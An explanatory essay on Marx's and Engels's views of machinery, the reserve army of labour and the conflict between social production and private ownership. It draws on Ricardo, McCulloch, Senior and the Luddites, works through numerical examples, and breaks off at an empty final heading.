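# Marx on social production, private ownership and technological unemployment, and how his predictions have fared

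## The terms of the question and how to test the predictions

Karl Marx (1818–1883) and Friedrich Engels (1820–1895) were German socialist thinkers who argued that under capitalism the way people make goods conflicts with the way they own them. Many people work together to make a product that one person or company owns. Marx and Engels expected this conflict to bring capitalism down, and they saw technological unemployment, which is unemployment caused by labour-saving methods, as one sign of it. Economists have argued repeatedly about machinery and jobs since before Marx wrote, over machines from the power loom to artificial intelligence.

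Take a cotton-spinning mill of 1862. In November of that year its owner told readers of *The Times* what the mill cost him while it stood idle, and Marx copied the figures into a notebook, *Relative Surplus Value (continued)*. The mill employed 800 people. Idle, it still cost about £6,000 a year, including £2,450 in rent. The yarn was the joint work of the 800, and Engels, in *Socialism*, a pamphlet of 1880, remarked of such goods that no one person could say "I made that; this is my product." It belonged to the manufacturer all the same. He could sell it, keep the proceeds, and decide how many of the 800 to employ the next year and with what machines. (He also bore the £6,000 when the mill stopped, which is the sort of fact a defender of private ownership starts from.)

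Does an arrangement of this kind undermine itself? And do its machines leave workers without work?

### A week's accounts

The means of production are the tools, machines, buildings, land and materials with which people make goods. In the mill, these were the spindles, the steam engine, the building and the raw cotton. The 800 workers owned none of them and lived by wage labour, selling their working time to someone who did.

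In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx divided the owner's spending into constant and variable capital. Constant capital is spent on machines, buildings and materials. He called it constant because he thought these things pass on to the product only the value they lose. A machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days passes on £1 a day. He called spending on wages variable capital because he thought workers add more value in a day than they are paid. The owner keeps the excess, which Marx called surplus value.

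In the following chapter Marx worked through one week's accounts for a mill with 10,000 spindles, using figures from a Manchester spinner. Cotton cost £342, wear on the machinery £20, rent £6, and coal, gas and oil £10, for a total constant capital of £378. Wages of £52 brought the outlay to £430. The yarn was worth £510, so surplus value was £80.

Marx then set the £378 aside, since on his account it merely reappears in the price of the yarn. The week's work added £132, of which £52 went to the workers and £80 to the owner. Dividing the £80 by the £52 gives his rate of surplus value, about 154 per cent. On this measure, the spinners covered their own wages in just under four hours of a ten-hour day and worked the rest for the owner. An accountant would have divided the £80 by the full £430 laid out and reported a return of 19 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but Marx used the first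 because he wanted to know how the working day was split.

The mill used £378 of constant capital and £52 of variable capital, a ratio of a little over seven to one. Marx called this ratio the composition of capital and expected it to rise as owners replaced workers with machines.

### What depends on the labour theory of value

Anyone can accept these accounts as bookkeeping, but Marx needed the labour theory of value to claim that the workers created the whole £132. According to this theory, the value of a commodity (a useful thing that people produce for sale) depends on the labour time needed to make it at the average skill and pace of the trade, so a slow weaver does not make more valuable cloth.

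The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Marx's argument for the labour theory of value in two steps. The first is that goods that exchange for one another must contain equal amounts of some third thing. The second is that labour is the only plausible candidate. Critics dispute both steps. In 1982 the economist John Roemer showed that one could build a theory with the same formal structure by treating corn, instead of labour, as the only commodity with the power to create more value than it costs.

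The theory also has a difficulty with profits. Suppose a second mill also spends £430 a week but has better machines, so that £404 goes on constant capital and only £26 on wages. If surplus value comes from labour alone, at the same 154 per cent, this mill makes £40 where the first made £80, which is half the rate of profit. Marx knew that real industries do not behave like that. He replied that prices depart systematically from labour values, and the task of deriving prices from values became known as the transformation problem. His own solution fails on technical grounds. Later economists found better ones, but by then the link between labour and price had become so indirect that the theory had lost much of its original appeal.

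Most economists today reject the labor theory of value. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen observed in 1989 that many Marxist economists rejected it too, a point that Jacobin's *Karl Marx Was Right* (2022) takes up. The theory still has advocates, including the economist Duncan Foley, whom Jacobin interviewed in *Defending the Labor Theory of Value* (2025). According to the interview's introduction, arcane mathematics has crowded out the more interesting philosophical and empirical questions.

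Much of Marx's argument about machinery does not depend on the labour theory of value. We can count hours to show that a machine lets one spinner do the work of six. The claim that competition forces owners to mechanise assumes only that buyers prefer cheaper yarn. Samuel Bowles, an economist who thinks the theory inconsistent and outdated, still restated Marx's account of how unemployment keeps workers obedient on ProMarket in 2018. An employer buys a worker's time, but no contract can fully specify how hard the worker will work. The employer gets the effort by threatening dismissal, which is effective only if another job is hard to find. A standing pool of unemployed people, Marx's "reserve army", makes other jobs hard to find.

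Without the labour theory of value, Marx loses the claim that profit can come only from living labour, and with it his simplest reason for expecting mechanisation to push the rate of profit down. Bowles notes that modern models also predict permanent unemployment, but they derive it from the problem of enforcing workers' effort, without involving machines. He finds Marx's own account of what maintains the reserve army of the unemployed "not entirely convincing". Permanent unemployment is therefore consistent with Marx's prediction, but it does not show that machinery is the cause.

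### Kinds of technological unemployment

Machines can put one person out of work, empty an industry of workers or, some fear, leave a whole country short of work. Campa (2018), in *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea*, considers each of these levels and finds technological unemployment hard to deny at the lower ones. American agriculture employed 41 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, but factories and then services took on the labour that farms no longer needed. Campa credits this to new industries and also to public policy and shorter working hours, which made employers hire more people than they otherwise would have.

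Duration matters as much as scale, and the two together give four cases.

| | Temporary | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | Hand weavers lose their work and find other jobs within a year or two | Hand weavers never find steady work again, while employers elsewhere are hiring |
| Whole economy | National unemployment rises as new methods spread, then falls back | Employers' total demand for labour drops and does not recover |

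American farm jobs disappeared permanently, but a trade can lose jobs for good even when the people who held them are unemployed only briefly. This makes the farm case easy to misclassify.

"Lasting" in the grid can describe either one person's unemployment or unemployment across the economy. Suppose machines displace ten people every month in an economy of 1,000 workers, and each of them needs five months to find a new job. At any moment 50 people are out of work, although none of them stays unemployed for long. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) attributes to the economist Joseph Schumpeter a similar view, that technological unemployment is temporary for the individual but constant for the economy. Marx's claim that capitalism always keeps a reserve army is also about unemployment across the economy, so evidence that most displaced workers soon find jobs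 does not refute it.

Economists have mostly not made these distinctions. The historians Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals back to their first issues and found 133 relevant articles that use the term "technological unemployment". Of these, 85 did not define it, 95 did not indicate how long the unemployment lasts, and 67 did not specify whether it affects individuals, trades or the whole economy. Ninety-seven articles stated or implied that technological unemployment is possible in theory and only four denied it, but the two historians warn that this agreement could be accidental because economists have not settled what they mean by the term. Only 36 of the articles held that it had actually occurred.

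Textbooks cover technological unemployment even less. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, used by generations of students, discussed it from the first edition in 1948. Küsters and Schneider did not find the term once in a sample of 43 textbooks from 2004 to 2014. About a third of the books described technology displacing workers, usually in a few lines, but none raised the concern that demand for labour might fall permanently.

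The looseness causes a practical problem. Suppose a study finds that a new machine put typesetters out of work and that most had other jobs three years later. One reader will take this as proof of technological unemployment and another as proof against it, even if they agree on all the facts. Küsters and Schneider propose a core definition, in which new methods displace workers who do not immediately find other work, and recommend always stating the scale and duration.

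### Four measures

The unemployment rate, the most obvious measure, can stay the same while jobs disappear. It is the number of people who have no job and are seeking one, as a share of those people plus everyone in work. The condition that they be seeking work comes from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour. It sensibly excludes people who have grown rich and stopped working, since machinery did not put them out of work, but it also excludes people who have given up looking. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults has 600 people in work and 40 looking for work, giving an unemployment rate of 6.25 per cent. If some years later 540 have jobs and 36 are looking, the rate is still 6.25 per cent, although 60 jobs have gone.

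The share of people in work reflects that loss, falling from 60 to 54 per cent. But it would fall by the same amount if the 60 people had gone to college or retired in comfort. It can also rise because of hardship, as when a father's wage no longer feeds the family and the children go to work in the mill. And a person with one day's work a week ordinarily counts as employed, whereas Marx and Engels included the underemployed in their reserve army.

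Real wages are money wages adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. They are the best single guide to whether workers can live better than before, but an average wage covers only people who still earn a wage. If five workers earn 10 shillings and five earn 20, the average is 15. If three of the low-paid lose their jobs, the average rises to just over 17 without anyone getting a pay increase. Real wages are also a poor guide to how hard people work for them. Bowles quotes Marx as saying that wages can rise while the price of labour, meaning pay for a given effort, falls.

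The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. In Marx's mill it was £52 out of £132, or 39 per cent. The figure depends on bookkeeping choices. Marx had already deducted £20 for wear on the machinery; if it is included in income, as in many national statistics, the share falls to 34 per cent. Statisticians must also decide how to divide the earnings of a self-employed shopkeeper, who is both worker and owner. The share often rises in a slump because profits fall faster than wages, so a rise does not necessarily mean that workers are better off.

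Real wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions, and much of the dispute over Marx turns on this. If the same prices apply to wages and output, then

labour share = real wage per worker ÷ real output per worker.

The share therefore falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay. Suppose the mill's £52 went to 52 workers at £1 each. New machines then double what each worker adds, prices stay the same, and the owner raises the wage by half.

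| | Before | After, all 52 kept | After, 13 dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in the week | £132 | £264 | £264 |
| Wage per worker | £1.00 | £1.50 | £1.50 |
| Total wages | £52 | £78 | £58.50 |
| Left for the owner | £80 | £186 | £205.50 |
| Labour share | 39% | 30% | 22% |

In the middle column, every worker can buy 50% more, but the workers' share of the product has fallen by a quarter. Marxists call a falling share relative impoverishment and a fall in what workers can actually buy absolute impoverishment. In the last column, the remaining 39 workers produce the whole £264. The real wage is just as high, and only a count of jobs would show that 13 people had left the mill.

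The same result holds inside Marx's own theory, where machines do not raise the value that an hour of labour creates. In his example, a spinner learns to do in six hours what used to take 36, so each pound of yarn receives a sixth of the new value it received before. In the table, the 52 workers would likewise still add £132, while the goods they live on halve in price. If their wages fell from £52 to £39, they could buy half as much again, and their share would be 30 per cent, as before. Rising real wages are therefore consistent with his theory of surplus value, though they contradict any prediction that workers must become absolutely poorer.

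The reserve army persists if a pool of people wanting work remains even at the peak of a boom. A fair test of whether it grows compares booms with booms and slumps with slumps, because comparing a depression year with an earlier prosperous one can show growth in almost any decade.

None of these figures shows what caused the unemployment. It can rise because of machines, a banking crisis or the loss of a foreign market, sometimes all at once. The economist Hans Staehle suggested in 1940 what one would need to know, and Küsters and Schneider reprint his list: how much labour the new method saves, how far that lowers costs, how much of the saving reaches the buyer as a lower price, and how strongly buyers respond. In Marx's mill, lower prices would be unlikely to save all the jobs, because wages made up only a tenth of the price of the yarn. A machine that halved the labour would lower that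 price by about 5 per cent, even if the machine cost nothing and the owner passed on the whole saving. To keep all its spinners, the mill would then have to sell twice as much yarn, and buyers rarely respond that strongly to so small a cut. Most of the displaced spinners would have to find work in another mill or trade.

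## The dispute over machinery before Marx, 1811 to 1848

Textile workers in the English Midlands and North attacked machinery on and off between 1811 and 1817, most intensely in the first two years. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, and became known as Luddites. The word now refers to anyone who dislikes new technology, which poorly describes the original Luddites' demands.

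### What the Luddites wanted

The movement began among the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire, who worked at home or in small shops for merchants called hosiers. Their main target was the wide knitting frame, which knitters had long used without complaint to make pantaloons (Randall 2006, *Riotous Assemblies*). They began to object when hosiers used it to produce flat cloth, which could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training. The knitters thought the "cut-ups" were ruining both their piece rates and the trade's reputation, and in one letter they told a hosier to give out no work unless it was "full fashion full price and proper size".

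Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold disabled the frames they objected to by removing a part. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. When attackers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they smashed the furniture and the wide frames but left the standard frames alone. Between attacks the knitters negotiated. Some hosiers agreed to pay better prices, but nobody could make the rest of the trade do the same, and when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreements, the frame-breaking resumed. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In July the House of Lords rejected the knitters' own bill to regulate the trade.

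Yorkshire is closer to the popular picture. The croppers there trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame threatened to abolish their craft. At Honley they smashed the one frame that James Brook, a small master, had recently bought, but left his hand shears untouched. Masters like Brook had bought frames reluctantly, because they could not otherwise match the costs of the big mills. The croppers cleared the frames from the small workshops within weeks, but in April 1812 they failed to take the fortified mill at Rawfolds, and the large owners went on using the machines. In Lancashire and Cheshire the target was the steam-powered loom, and attacks on weaving factories merged with riots over food prices.

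Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, doubts that machinery was the main cause of the attacks. Wartime trade restrictions had closed foreign markets, and bad harvests had made food expensive. The attacks died away when the government lifted the restrictions and food prices eased. Some wage concessions and the use of many soldiers and spies also helped end them. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Trade restrictions and food prices explain the timing of the attacks well, but they explain less about the croppers, whose craft the shearing frame would have threatened even if bread had been cheap.

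### Compensation theory

Most economists of the day thought workers displaced by machinery would find other jobs. Marx later named this view compensation theory and devoted a section of *Capital* to arguing against it. The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch gave the fullest early statement of the view. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) follows his writings from 1820 onwards.

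McCulloch's argument rested mainly on cheaper goods. Suppose an invention lets a tenth of the labour make the same amount of cotton cloth, and the price falls by nine-tenths. Buyers will want far more cloth, so the mills will still need many of their workers. Even if buyers want no more cloth than before, a family that used to spend £10 a year on it will have £9 to spend on other things, and workers will move to the trades that supply them. Either way, McCulloch wrote in 1821, society's total demand would not be "in the slightest degree impaired".

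He also pointed to two other sources of work. Workers are needed to build the machines, and lower prices leave every class with more to spare, so people save more and employers can use the new savings to hire. Machine-making is unlikely to replace all the lost jobs by itself, since an owner would have no reason to buy machines that cost as much to build and repair as they saved in wages. New savings could pay for enough jobs to replace them, but only after people have accumulated the money.

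The argument holds only if the freed money is spent. McCulloch took this assumption from the law of markets, which James Mill and the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had already put forward. Under this law, people produce in order to buy, so demand in general cannot fall short of production.

The English economist Nassau Senior accepted that machinery could hurt workers in a particular trade. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), he described a small screw he had seen in Birmingham with which one man could cut as many corkscrew shanks as sixty had before. Demand for corkscrews was limited, so some of the makers must have lost their jobs. But every buyer of a corkscrew now had a little money left over to employ someone else, and Senior concluded that wages elsewhere must have risen by as much as they fell among corkscrew-makers. His conclusion concerns the average wage of all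 labourers and does not establish whether the displaced makers found other work.

### Ricardo's £20,000

David Ricardo, the most respected economist in Britain, had agreed with all this. In March 1820 he wrote to McCulloch to correct him for seeming to doubt that machinery was generally beneficial, and McCulloch then strengthened his case in print. But Ricardo later changed his mind. When he revised *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* for its third edition, published in 1821, he added a chapter in which he wrote that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to the labourers.

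His example is a capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 per cent, which leaves £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he sets half the men to building a machine.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
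|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Finished machine at start of year | none | none | £7,500 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

Nobody loses a job in the year the machine is built. The owner pays out the full £13,000 in wages, but only half the men are producing food, so he ends the year with £7,500 worth of food and a machine worth another £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the food, which leaves £5,500 to support workers. The machine is worth as much as the missing food, but it can't feed them. At £20 a year each, £13,000 would employ 650 people and £5,500 would employ 275, so 375 become redundant.

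The owner is no worse off, since his capital is still £20,000 (£7,000 in buildings, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 for wages) and he still makes £2,000 a year. If the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 buys more. But the gross produce, Ricardo's term for the whole output from which both wages and profits come, falls from £15,000 to £7,500, while the net produce, here the profit, stays the same. Ricardo said he had been wrong to assume that the two always rise together. Owners live on the net produce and workers depend on the gross, so a decision that is sound for the owner can leave workers without a livelihood. Ricardo therefore concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

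For every £1 of wages, the owner begins with £0.54 in buildings and tools and ends with about £2.64 in buildings and machinery. Marx later called this kind of change a rise in the composition of capital.

### Ricardo's own qualifications

Ricardo did not want machinery to be discouraged. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions come gradually. They mostly influence where owners invest new savings, and seldom divert capital already used to pay wages. On this more realistic account, the demand for labour grows with capital but more slowly, because a rising share of each addition to capital goes into machines.

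The owner's savings also make up for the loss. If goods are cheaper, the owner can live as well as before on less than £2,000 and invest the difference each year. Ricardo expected these savings soon to exceed the gross produce originally lost. A machine productive enough to maintain the total quantity of goods would cause no such loss and would benefit every class.

His last reason was foreign competition. If a country prevents its capitalists from using machines, they will take their capital abroad, and it will no longer employ anyone at home. Machines used at home still need people to build and work them. A country that refused machinery would also trade on bad terms, exchanging goods that took two days' labour for foreign goods that took one.

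### The replies

In an angry letter of 5 June 1821, which Ishii quotes, McCulloch complained that nothing could harm political economy more than a leading economist defending one set of opinions one day and surrendering them the next. He accused Ricardo of joining Thomas Malthus and the Swiss economist Sismondi, who believed that an economy could produce more than it could sell. Ricardo answered that his case was the opposite. In his case no food went unsold, because the food and its buyers disappeared together. Low prices do not help people who have lost their wages. McCulloch apologised for the comparison with Malthus and turned to a stronger argument.

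McCulloch objected that Ricardo's capitalist had no reason to buy the machine, since it would give him the same £2,000 as before. No sensible person would tie up his fortune in a machine for that, when a change of fashion could leave him with nothing to sell. McCulloch argued that owners buy machines to produce the usual quantity at a lower cost, and that competition then lowers the price and raises sales. He thought output could not fall without the price rising.

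This objection holds against Ricardo's example as he wrote it, but not against the principle. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) found assumptions under which his exact figures hold. They assume that the machine works only on one of the better grades of land. The first capitalist to consider the machine adopts it because he expects an extra profit. Once it is in use, the landlord takes that extra profit by raising the rent on that land. The worst land in cultivation is farmed as before, which keeps the rate of profit at 10 per cent. Employment falls from 13,000 units to 5,500. The jobs come back if the landlords spend the extra rent on luxuries made entirely by hand, but only when that extra rent reaches about £8,250 a year, more than four times the capitalist's whole profit. Machinery can therefore harm workers under competition, though reproducing Ricardo's numbers requires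 special assumptions.

Senior's reply is better because it identifies which part of the example does the harm. He retold the story with men instead of pounds. Twenty men produce enough to support 26, and the other six make things for their employer. Ten of the twenty then spend a year building a machine that, with seven men to run it, supports only 13. The employer still has his six, and 13 people have lost their support. Senior pointed out that the loss came from the machine's cost, which the employer met by taking men away from producing food, and not from its power to save labour. If the employer had paid for it out of profits, by putting five of his own six men on the job for two years, nobody would have lost their support. There would also have been no lasting loss if the machine had supported 30 people instead of 13.

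He then denied that the bad case ever occurs, saying he knew of no recorded instance in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's annual output. He cited home consumption of cotton cloth, which had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. This is strong evidence against Ricardo's claim that machinery "frequently" reduces output. But the 76 per cent rise in cloth consumption doesn't show how many jobs there were or how hand weavers were living.

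Senior made one exception, for horses, because they consume food. On an estate of 500 acres, fifty families might grow just enough for themselves. The landlord could turn it into a single farm where ten families and ten horses grew food for thirty families. Total output would fall and his rent would rise, exactly as in Ricardo's case. Senior said that this was then happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there, but he expected the eventual results to be good.

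### Engels and the reserve army

Friedrich Engels arrived in Manchester in November 1842, aged 22, to work for a textile firm in which his father was a partner. Work was scarce at the time. *Engels, Marx, Malthus, and the Machine* (Sherwood, 1985) cites an estimate that in the manufacturing districts in 1842–43 only 21 per cent of workers over twelve had full-time work, while 43 per cent worked part-time and 36 per cent had no work.

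Engels addressed the argument about cheaper goods in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He conceded that lower prices increase consumption and lead to new factories. But he argued that these factories take years to build and then hire women and children at half or two-thirds of a man's wage. A man who does manage to learn a new branch of work, he added, soon loses that to a machine too. His evidence came from figures collected by James Leach, a Manchester leader of the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote. Leach counted 1,083 fewer mule spinners in 35 factories in 1841 than in 1829, although those factories had added 99,429 spindles.

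Leach's figures cover one occupation in selected mills, and Engels generalised too freely from them. Sherwood notes that total employment in cotton, including both hand and factory workers, kept growing for most of the period. Engels thought the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, made the adult spinner superfluous, but men dominated mule spinning until the 1960s. He also overlooked much of the work that growth was creating in shops, services and older crafts. His point about delay and lower pay holds up better than his claim that machines had permanently displaced large numbers of workers.

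Engels explained the reserve army by the trade cycle as well as machinery. He acknowledged that demand for labour in England had grown for sixty years, yet there was always a surplus of workers. Each manufacturer exports without knowing how much his rivals are sending or how much is already in the warehouses. Sooner or later the market is full, prices fall, and the mills close or go on short time. Once merchants have sold the stocks, orders return, speculators push up prices, and every mill needs more workers at once. The cycle took five or six years. To meet the rush, industry needs workers whom it does not employ the rest of the time, and Engels called them an "unemployed reserve army". They swept streets, sold matches and oranges, and collected horse dung from the roads. He put the surplus population at a million and a half in England and Wales, but this was the average number receiving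 poor relief, many of them in farming districts, and it left out those who would not apply.

Engels said that a reserve of unemployed workers exists at all times except "the brief periods of highest prosperity". That is weaker than the claim that there is always one under capitalism, since it allows for full employment at the top of a boom. It fits his recollection that the unemployed men he saw on every Manchester street corner in November 1842 gradually disappeared over the following months as the mills reopened. But he predicted that each crisis would be worse than the last.

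Marx took the idea of the reserve army, and its connection with the trade cycle, from Engels. Ricardo, a respected economist, had admitted that machinery could make workers redundant while profits held up, and Marx drew on this too. Sherwood credits much of Marx's argument about the longer run to John Barton, who had argued in 1817 that a growing share of a nation's wealth was going into machinery, so that wealth could increase faster than the demand for labour.

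Marx disagreed with Engels about the role of births in refilling the reserve of labour. Engels had accepted part of Malthus's theory of population: good times raise wages, so workers marry earlier and have more children, who refill the reserve. Marx thought this was far too slow for employers in a boom, who could get extra hands sooner by replacing workers with machines. On this view, workers could not escape by having smaller families, as followers of Malthus advised, because scarce labour would raise wages and give employers a reason to mechanise. Ricardo had come close to saying this in 1821, when he wrote that machinery and labour "are in constant competition" and that employers often could not use the machine until wages rose.

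## Marx and Engels on social production and private ownership

Ricardo had shown that a machine could maintain its owner's profit while depriving workers of their livelihood. Marx and Engels asked why the owner alone should make the decisions when so many people worked the machines. They answered that factories still used a rule of ownership from the age of the craftsman.

Engels stated the argument most sharply in a text he wrote in 1877 and republished in 1880 as *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*:

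1. In the Middle Ages a peasant or craftsman usually owned his tools, which were small enough for one person to use, and his raw material. What he made with them was his, and nobody had reason to ask whose it was.
2. Capitalists brought tools and workers together, first in workshops and then in factories. The power loom replaced the hand loom, and the steam hammer replaced the blacksmith's. Only a group could work the new equipment, so the product became the joint work of many people.
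3. The rule of ownership stayed the same: the product belonged to whoever owned the means of production. This rule had once given a man what he made himself. Now it gave the factory owner what other people made.
4. Factories sold in the same markets as craftsmen and produced far more cheaply. The craftsmen's tools became worthless and they had to work for wages. Wage labour had been a sideline for farm hands with a few acres, or a stage for journeymen who expected to become masters. For most people it became permanent.
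5. Goods now come from social production, meaning production that many people can carry out only together, but private appropriation, the old rule about who owns the product, still applies to them. Engels thought this mismatch lay behind all the great social conflicts of his time, and that it would last until society as a whole owned the means of production.

The history was more complicated than this. The Nottinghamshire stocking-knitters were neither independent craftsmen nor factory hands. Guild apprentices and journeymen did not own the goods they helped make, and Engels had to add that they worked more for training than for pay.

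### Marx's own versions

Marx's best-known statement of the conflict, in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, is about societies in general and does not mention factories. Marx argued that a society's productive forces (equipment, materials, and workers' strength and knowledge) grow over time. Its relations of production, which in legal terms are property relations, determine who controls these forces. For a while the property relations help the productive forces grow, but later they become "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. Marx added that no social order falls before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

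The preface is only a few pages long, and Sayer (1987) complains in *The Violence of Abstraction* that Marx left the preface's key terms undefined or defined them by one another. Marx did not say how to tell when a property system had become a fetter.

Marx turned to capitalism in particular in chapter 32 of *Capital Volume One*. He thought small-scale ownership allowed a worker to develop as an individual, and he compared the artisan handling his tool to a virtuoso. But he argued that scattered owners could not organise large-scale cooperation or apply science to production, and he agreed with the French socialist Constantin Pecqueur that to preserve their system for ever would be "to decree universal mediocrity".

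The chapter describes people losing their property in stages. First a few people took land and tools from the many, often by force. Then large capitalists took over small ones, which Marx called the centralisation of capital. As firms grew, so did the working class, and workers learned to organise through factory work itself. In the end, he wrote, the "monopoly of capital becomes a fetter" on production, and the workers take the means of production from the few who still own them. He expected this last stage to be quicker and less violent than the first, because the many would be dispossessing the few.

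Marx summed up the sequence in a phrase from the German philosopher Hegel, "negation of negation". Harry Cleaver explains in his study guide *The Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation* that for Hegel each negation destroys something, keeps something and creates something. Capitalism destroyed the craftsman's personal property but kept private property. The revolution would end private ownership of the means of production but keep large-scale cooperation, so craftsmen would not get their old workshops back. Engels pictured society owning the factories and individuals owning what they consumed.

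### From competition to crisis

Engels saw the mismatch between social production and private ownership first in the conflict between workers and owners. A craftsman owned his tools and did the work himself, but in the factory one group owned the tools and another, with nothing to sell but its labour, did the work.

He also saw it in the contrast between order inside each firm and disorder outside. A mill owner knows how many spindles he has and what each will spin tomorrow, but not what his rivals are about to bring to market. In 1845 Engels had blamed this ignorance for the trade cycle. He now called it the anarchy of production and argued that better organisation inside the factory made it worse. A well-run factory could undersell every other producer in its trade, so the rest had to match it or close.

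Competition forces owners to mechanise. The 10,000-spindle mill in Marx's example spent £430 a week and sold its yarn for £510. If a new machine halved the £52 wage bill and cost £6 a week in wear and fuel, the same yarn would cost £410 to make.

| Weekly profit | Mill with the machine | Mill without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone buys it | – | £80 |
| One mill has it, yarn sells for £510 | £100 | £80 |
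| Most mills have it, yarn sells for £490 | £80 | £60 |

The first buyer gains £20 a week until the others follow and the price drops. After that, owners who use the machine make no more than they did before, but an owner who refused it is £20 worse off. Four such rounds would leave him with no profit. This can happen without any owner being greedy or wanting fewer workers. Machines also refill the reserve army of unemployed workers from which owners hire in the next boom.

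Owners face the same pressure to produce more, and Engels thought markets could not grow as fast as production, which led to the third form of the conflict, recurrent crises. He dated the first general crisis to 1825 and counted five by 1877, with a sixth under way, or roughly one every ten years. In a crisis, mills stand idle beside full warehouses while spinners who need clothes are out of work. The machines, materials and workers are all available, but private owners will not put them to work unless they expect to sell at a profit. Engels reported losses of £22.75 million in the German iron industry alone between 1873 and 1878.

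Engels's argument is weak because he asserted that markets must lag behind production without showing why. An economist who accepted Say's law, as McCulloch did, would have answered that producers can make too much of one thing but not of everything at once. The crises were strong evidence against that answer. But they show only that markets sometimes fail to absorb what factories make, not that each crisis brings the system closer to its end, as Engels claimed.

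### Companies, trusts and the state

Marx and Engels thought that owners were already giving up individual ownership. Marx discussed this mainly in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published in 1894 from the manuscripts Marx left at his death. Some businesses had become too large for one person to finance, so many investors pooled their money in joint-stock companies and held shares. Marx described this as "the abolition of capital as private property" within capitalism itself.

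A man who owned and ran a mill could regard his profit of £80 a week as a reward for doing both. If he sells the mill to a company that hires a manager at £5 a week, the other £75 goes to shareholders who may have no part in running it. Marx concluded that profit was now plainly a payment for owning, and that the manager was simply a skilled worker. A defender of the shareholders would say that they bear the losses and choose which ventures get the money. Marx had little patience with this defence because he thought the big speculators were risking other people's savings. Engels added the example of the Panama Canal promoters, who had taken one and a half billion francs from the French public.

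Marx saw the workers' co-operative factory, like the joint-stock company, as a transitional form. Its members owned the factory together, so the conflict between capital and labour disappeared inside it. However, they became "their own capitalist" and repeated many faults of the existing system. He thought co-operatives could not have arisen without the factories and credit that capitalism had created.

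By the time Engels edited the manuscript, whole industries were combining. Firms formed cartels, in which a committee fixed how much each could produce and shared out the orders. When members broke the agreement, the firms merged. Engels's example was the United Alkali company, formed in 1890, which brought all British alkali production into one firm with a capital of £6 million. The former owners received about £5 million of this in shares. (He counted 48 works in the pamphlet and "more than thirty" in his note to Marx's text.) One management now planned the output of an entire industry, and Engels saw this as competition giving way to planning. He expected the state to take over next, beginning with the post office, the telegraphs and the railways.

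Engels did not regard state ownership as socialism. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had taken over the main Prussian railways for use in war, and Engels joked that if this was socialist, then so was the regimental tailor. Railway workers still earned wages from an owner they did not control. For Engels, companies, trusts and state railways showed only that salaried employees could now do everything that owners had once done. He thought capitalists had admitted in practice that production was social, while still keeping the profits.

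Trusts complicate the rest of his argument, though. A firm that controls an industry can put off buying a better machine and hold back output to keep up the price, so monopoly weakens the pressure that was supposed to drive mechanisation and crises. Engels expected trusts to fall because he thought no nation would put up with such open exploitation by a small group of shareholders. This political prediction does not require the economy to break down.

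Engels described the end of capitalism in more detail than Marx did. In his account, the workers take political power and turn the means of production into state property. Society then plans production according to need. Since no class is left to hold down, the state has less and less to do and "dies out", leaving only the management of production. Neither man explained how the planning would work, which was later debated at length. In a footnote to chapter 32 of *Capital*, Marx quoted the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), in which he and Engels had called the fall of the capitalists and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable".

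### In what sense is it a contradiction?

Private ownership of a jointly made product involves no logical contradiction. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, but "Eight hundred people made this yarn" and "the yarn belongs to the manufacturer" were both true in 1862.

Engels's claim makes better sense as one about function, namely that a rule that suited one way of producing obstructs another. Marx suggested this reading in 1859, when he said that the antagonism came from the social conditions in which people live and did not mean hostility between individuals. *Reading Capital* (Althusser and Balibar, 1968) accordingly separates the struggle between classes from the structural antagonism between productive forces and relations of production. The distinction is useful because either could occur without the other. Workers might strike over pay in an economy where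 private ownership did not obstruct production, and owners might leave machinery idle in a country that never had a strike.

Conflicts of function can last a long time, and people can often reduce them. Governments can limit working hours, investors can pool their capital, and banks can lend to sound firms in a panic. Marx and Engels read the joint-stock company as a sign that private ownership was dissolving. A critic can read it as a successful repair to private ownership, because it let owners jointly build railways that none could have afforded alone.

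Some Marxists, including the philosopher Sean Sayers, object to accounts like this one that leave out dialectic, the Hegelian idea of development through opposition. Sayers considers it a necessary basis for any adequate theory of history. But "negation of negation" describes a pattern, and judging whether private ownership will fall also requires evidence of what it does to production. Cleaver, who takes Marx's debt to Hegel seriously, suggests that a workers' revolution might break the dialectical pattern altogether.

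### Joint work and joint ownership

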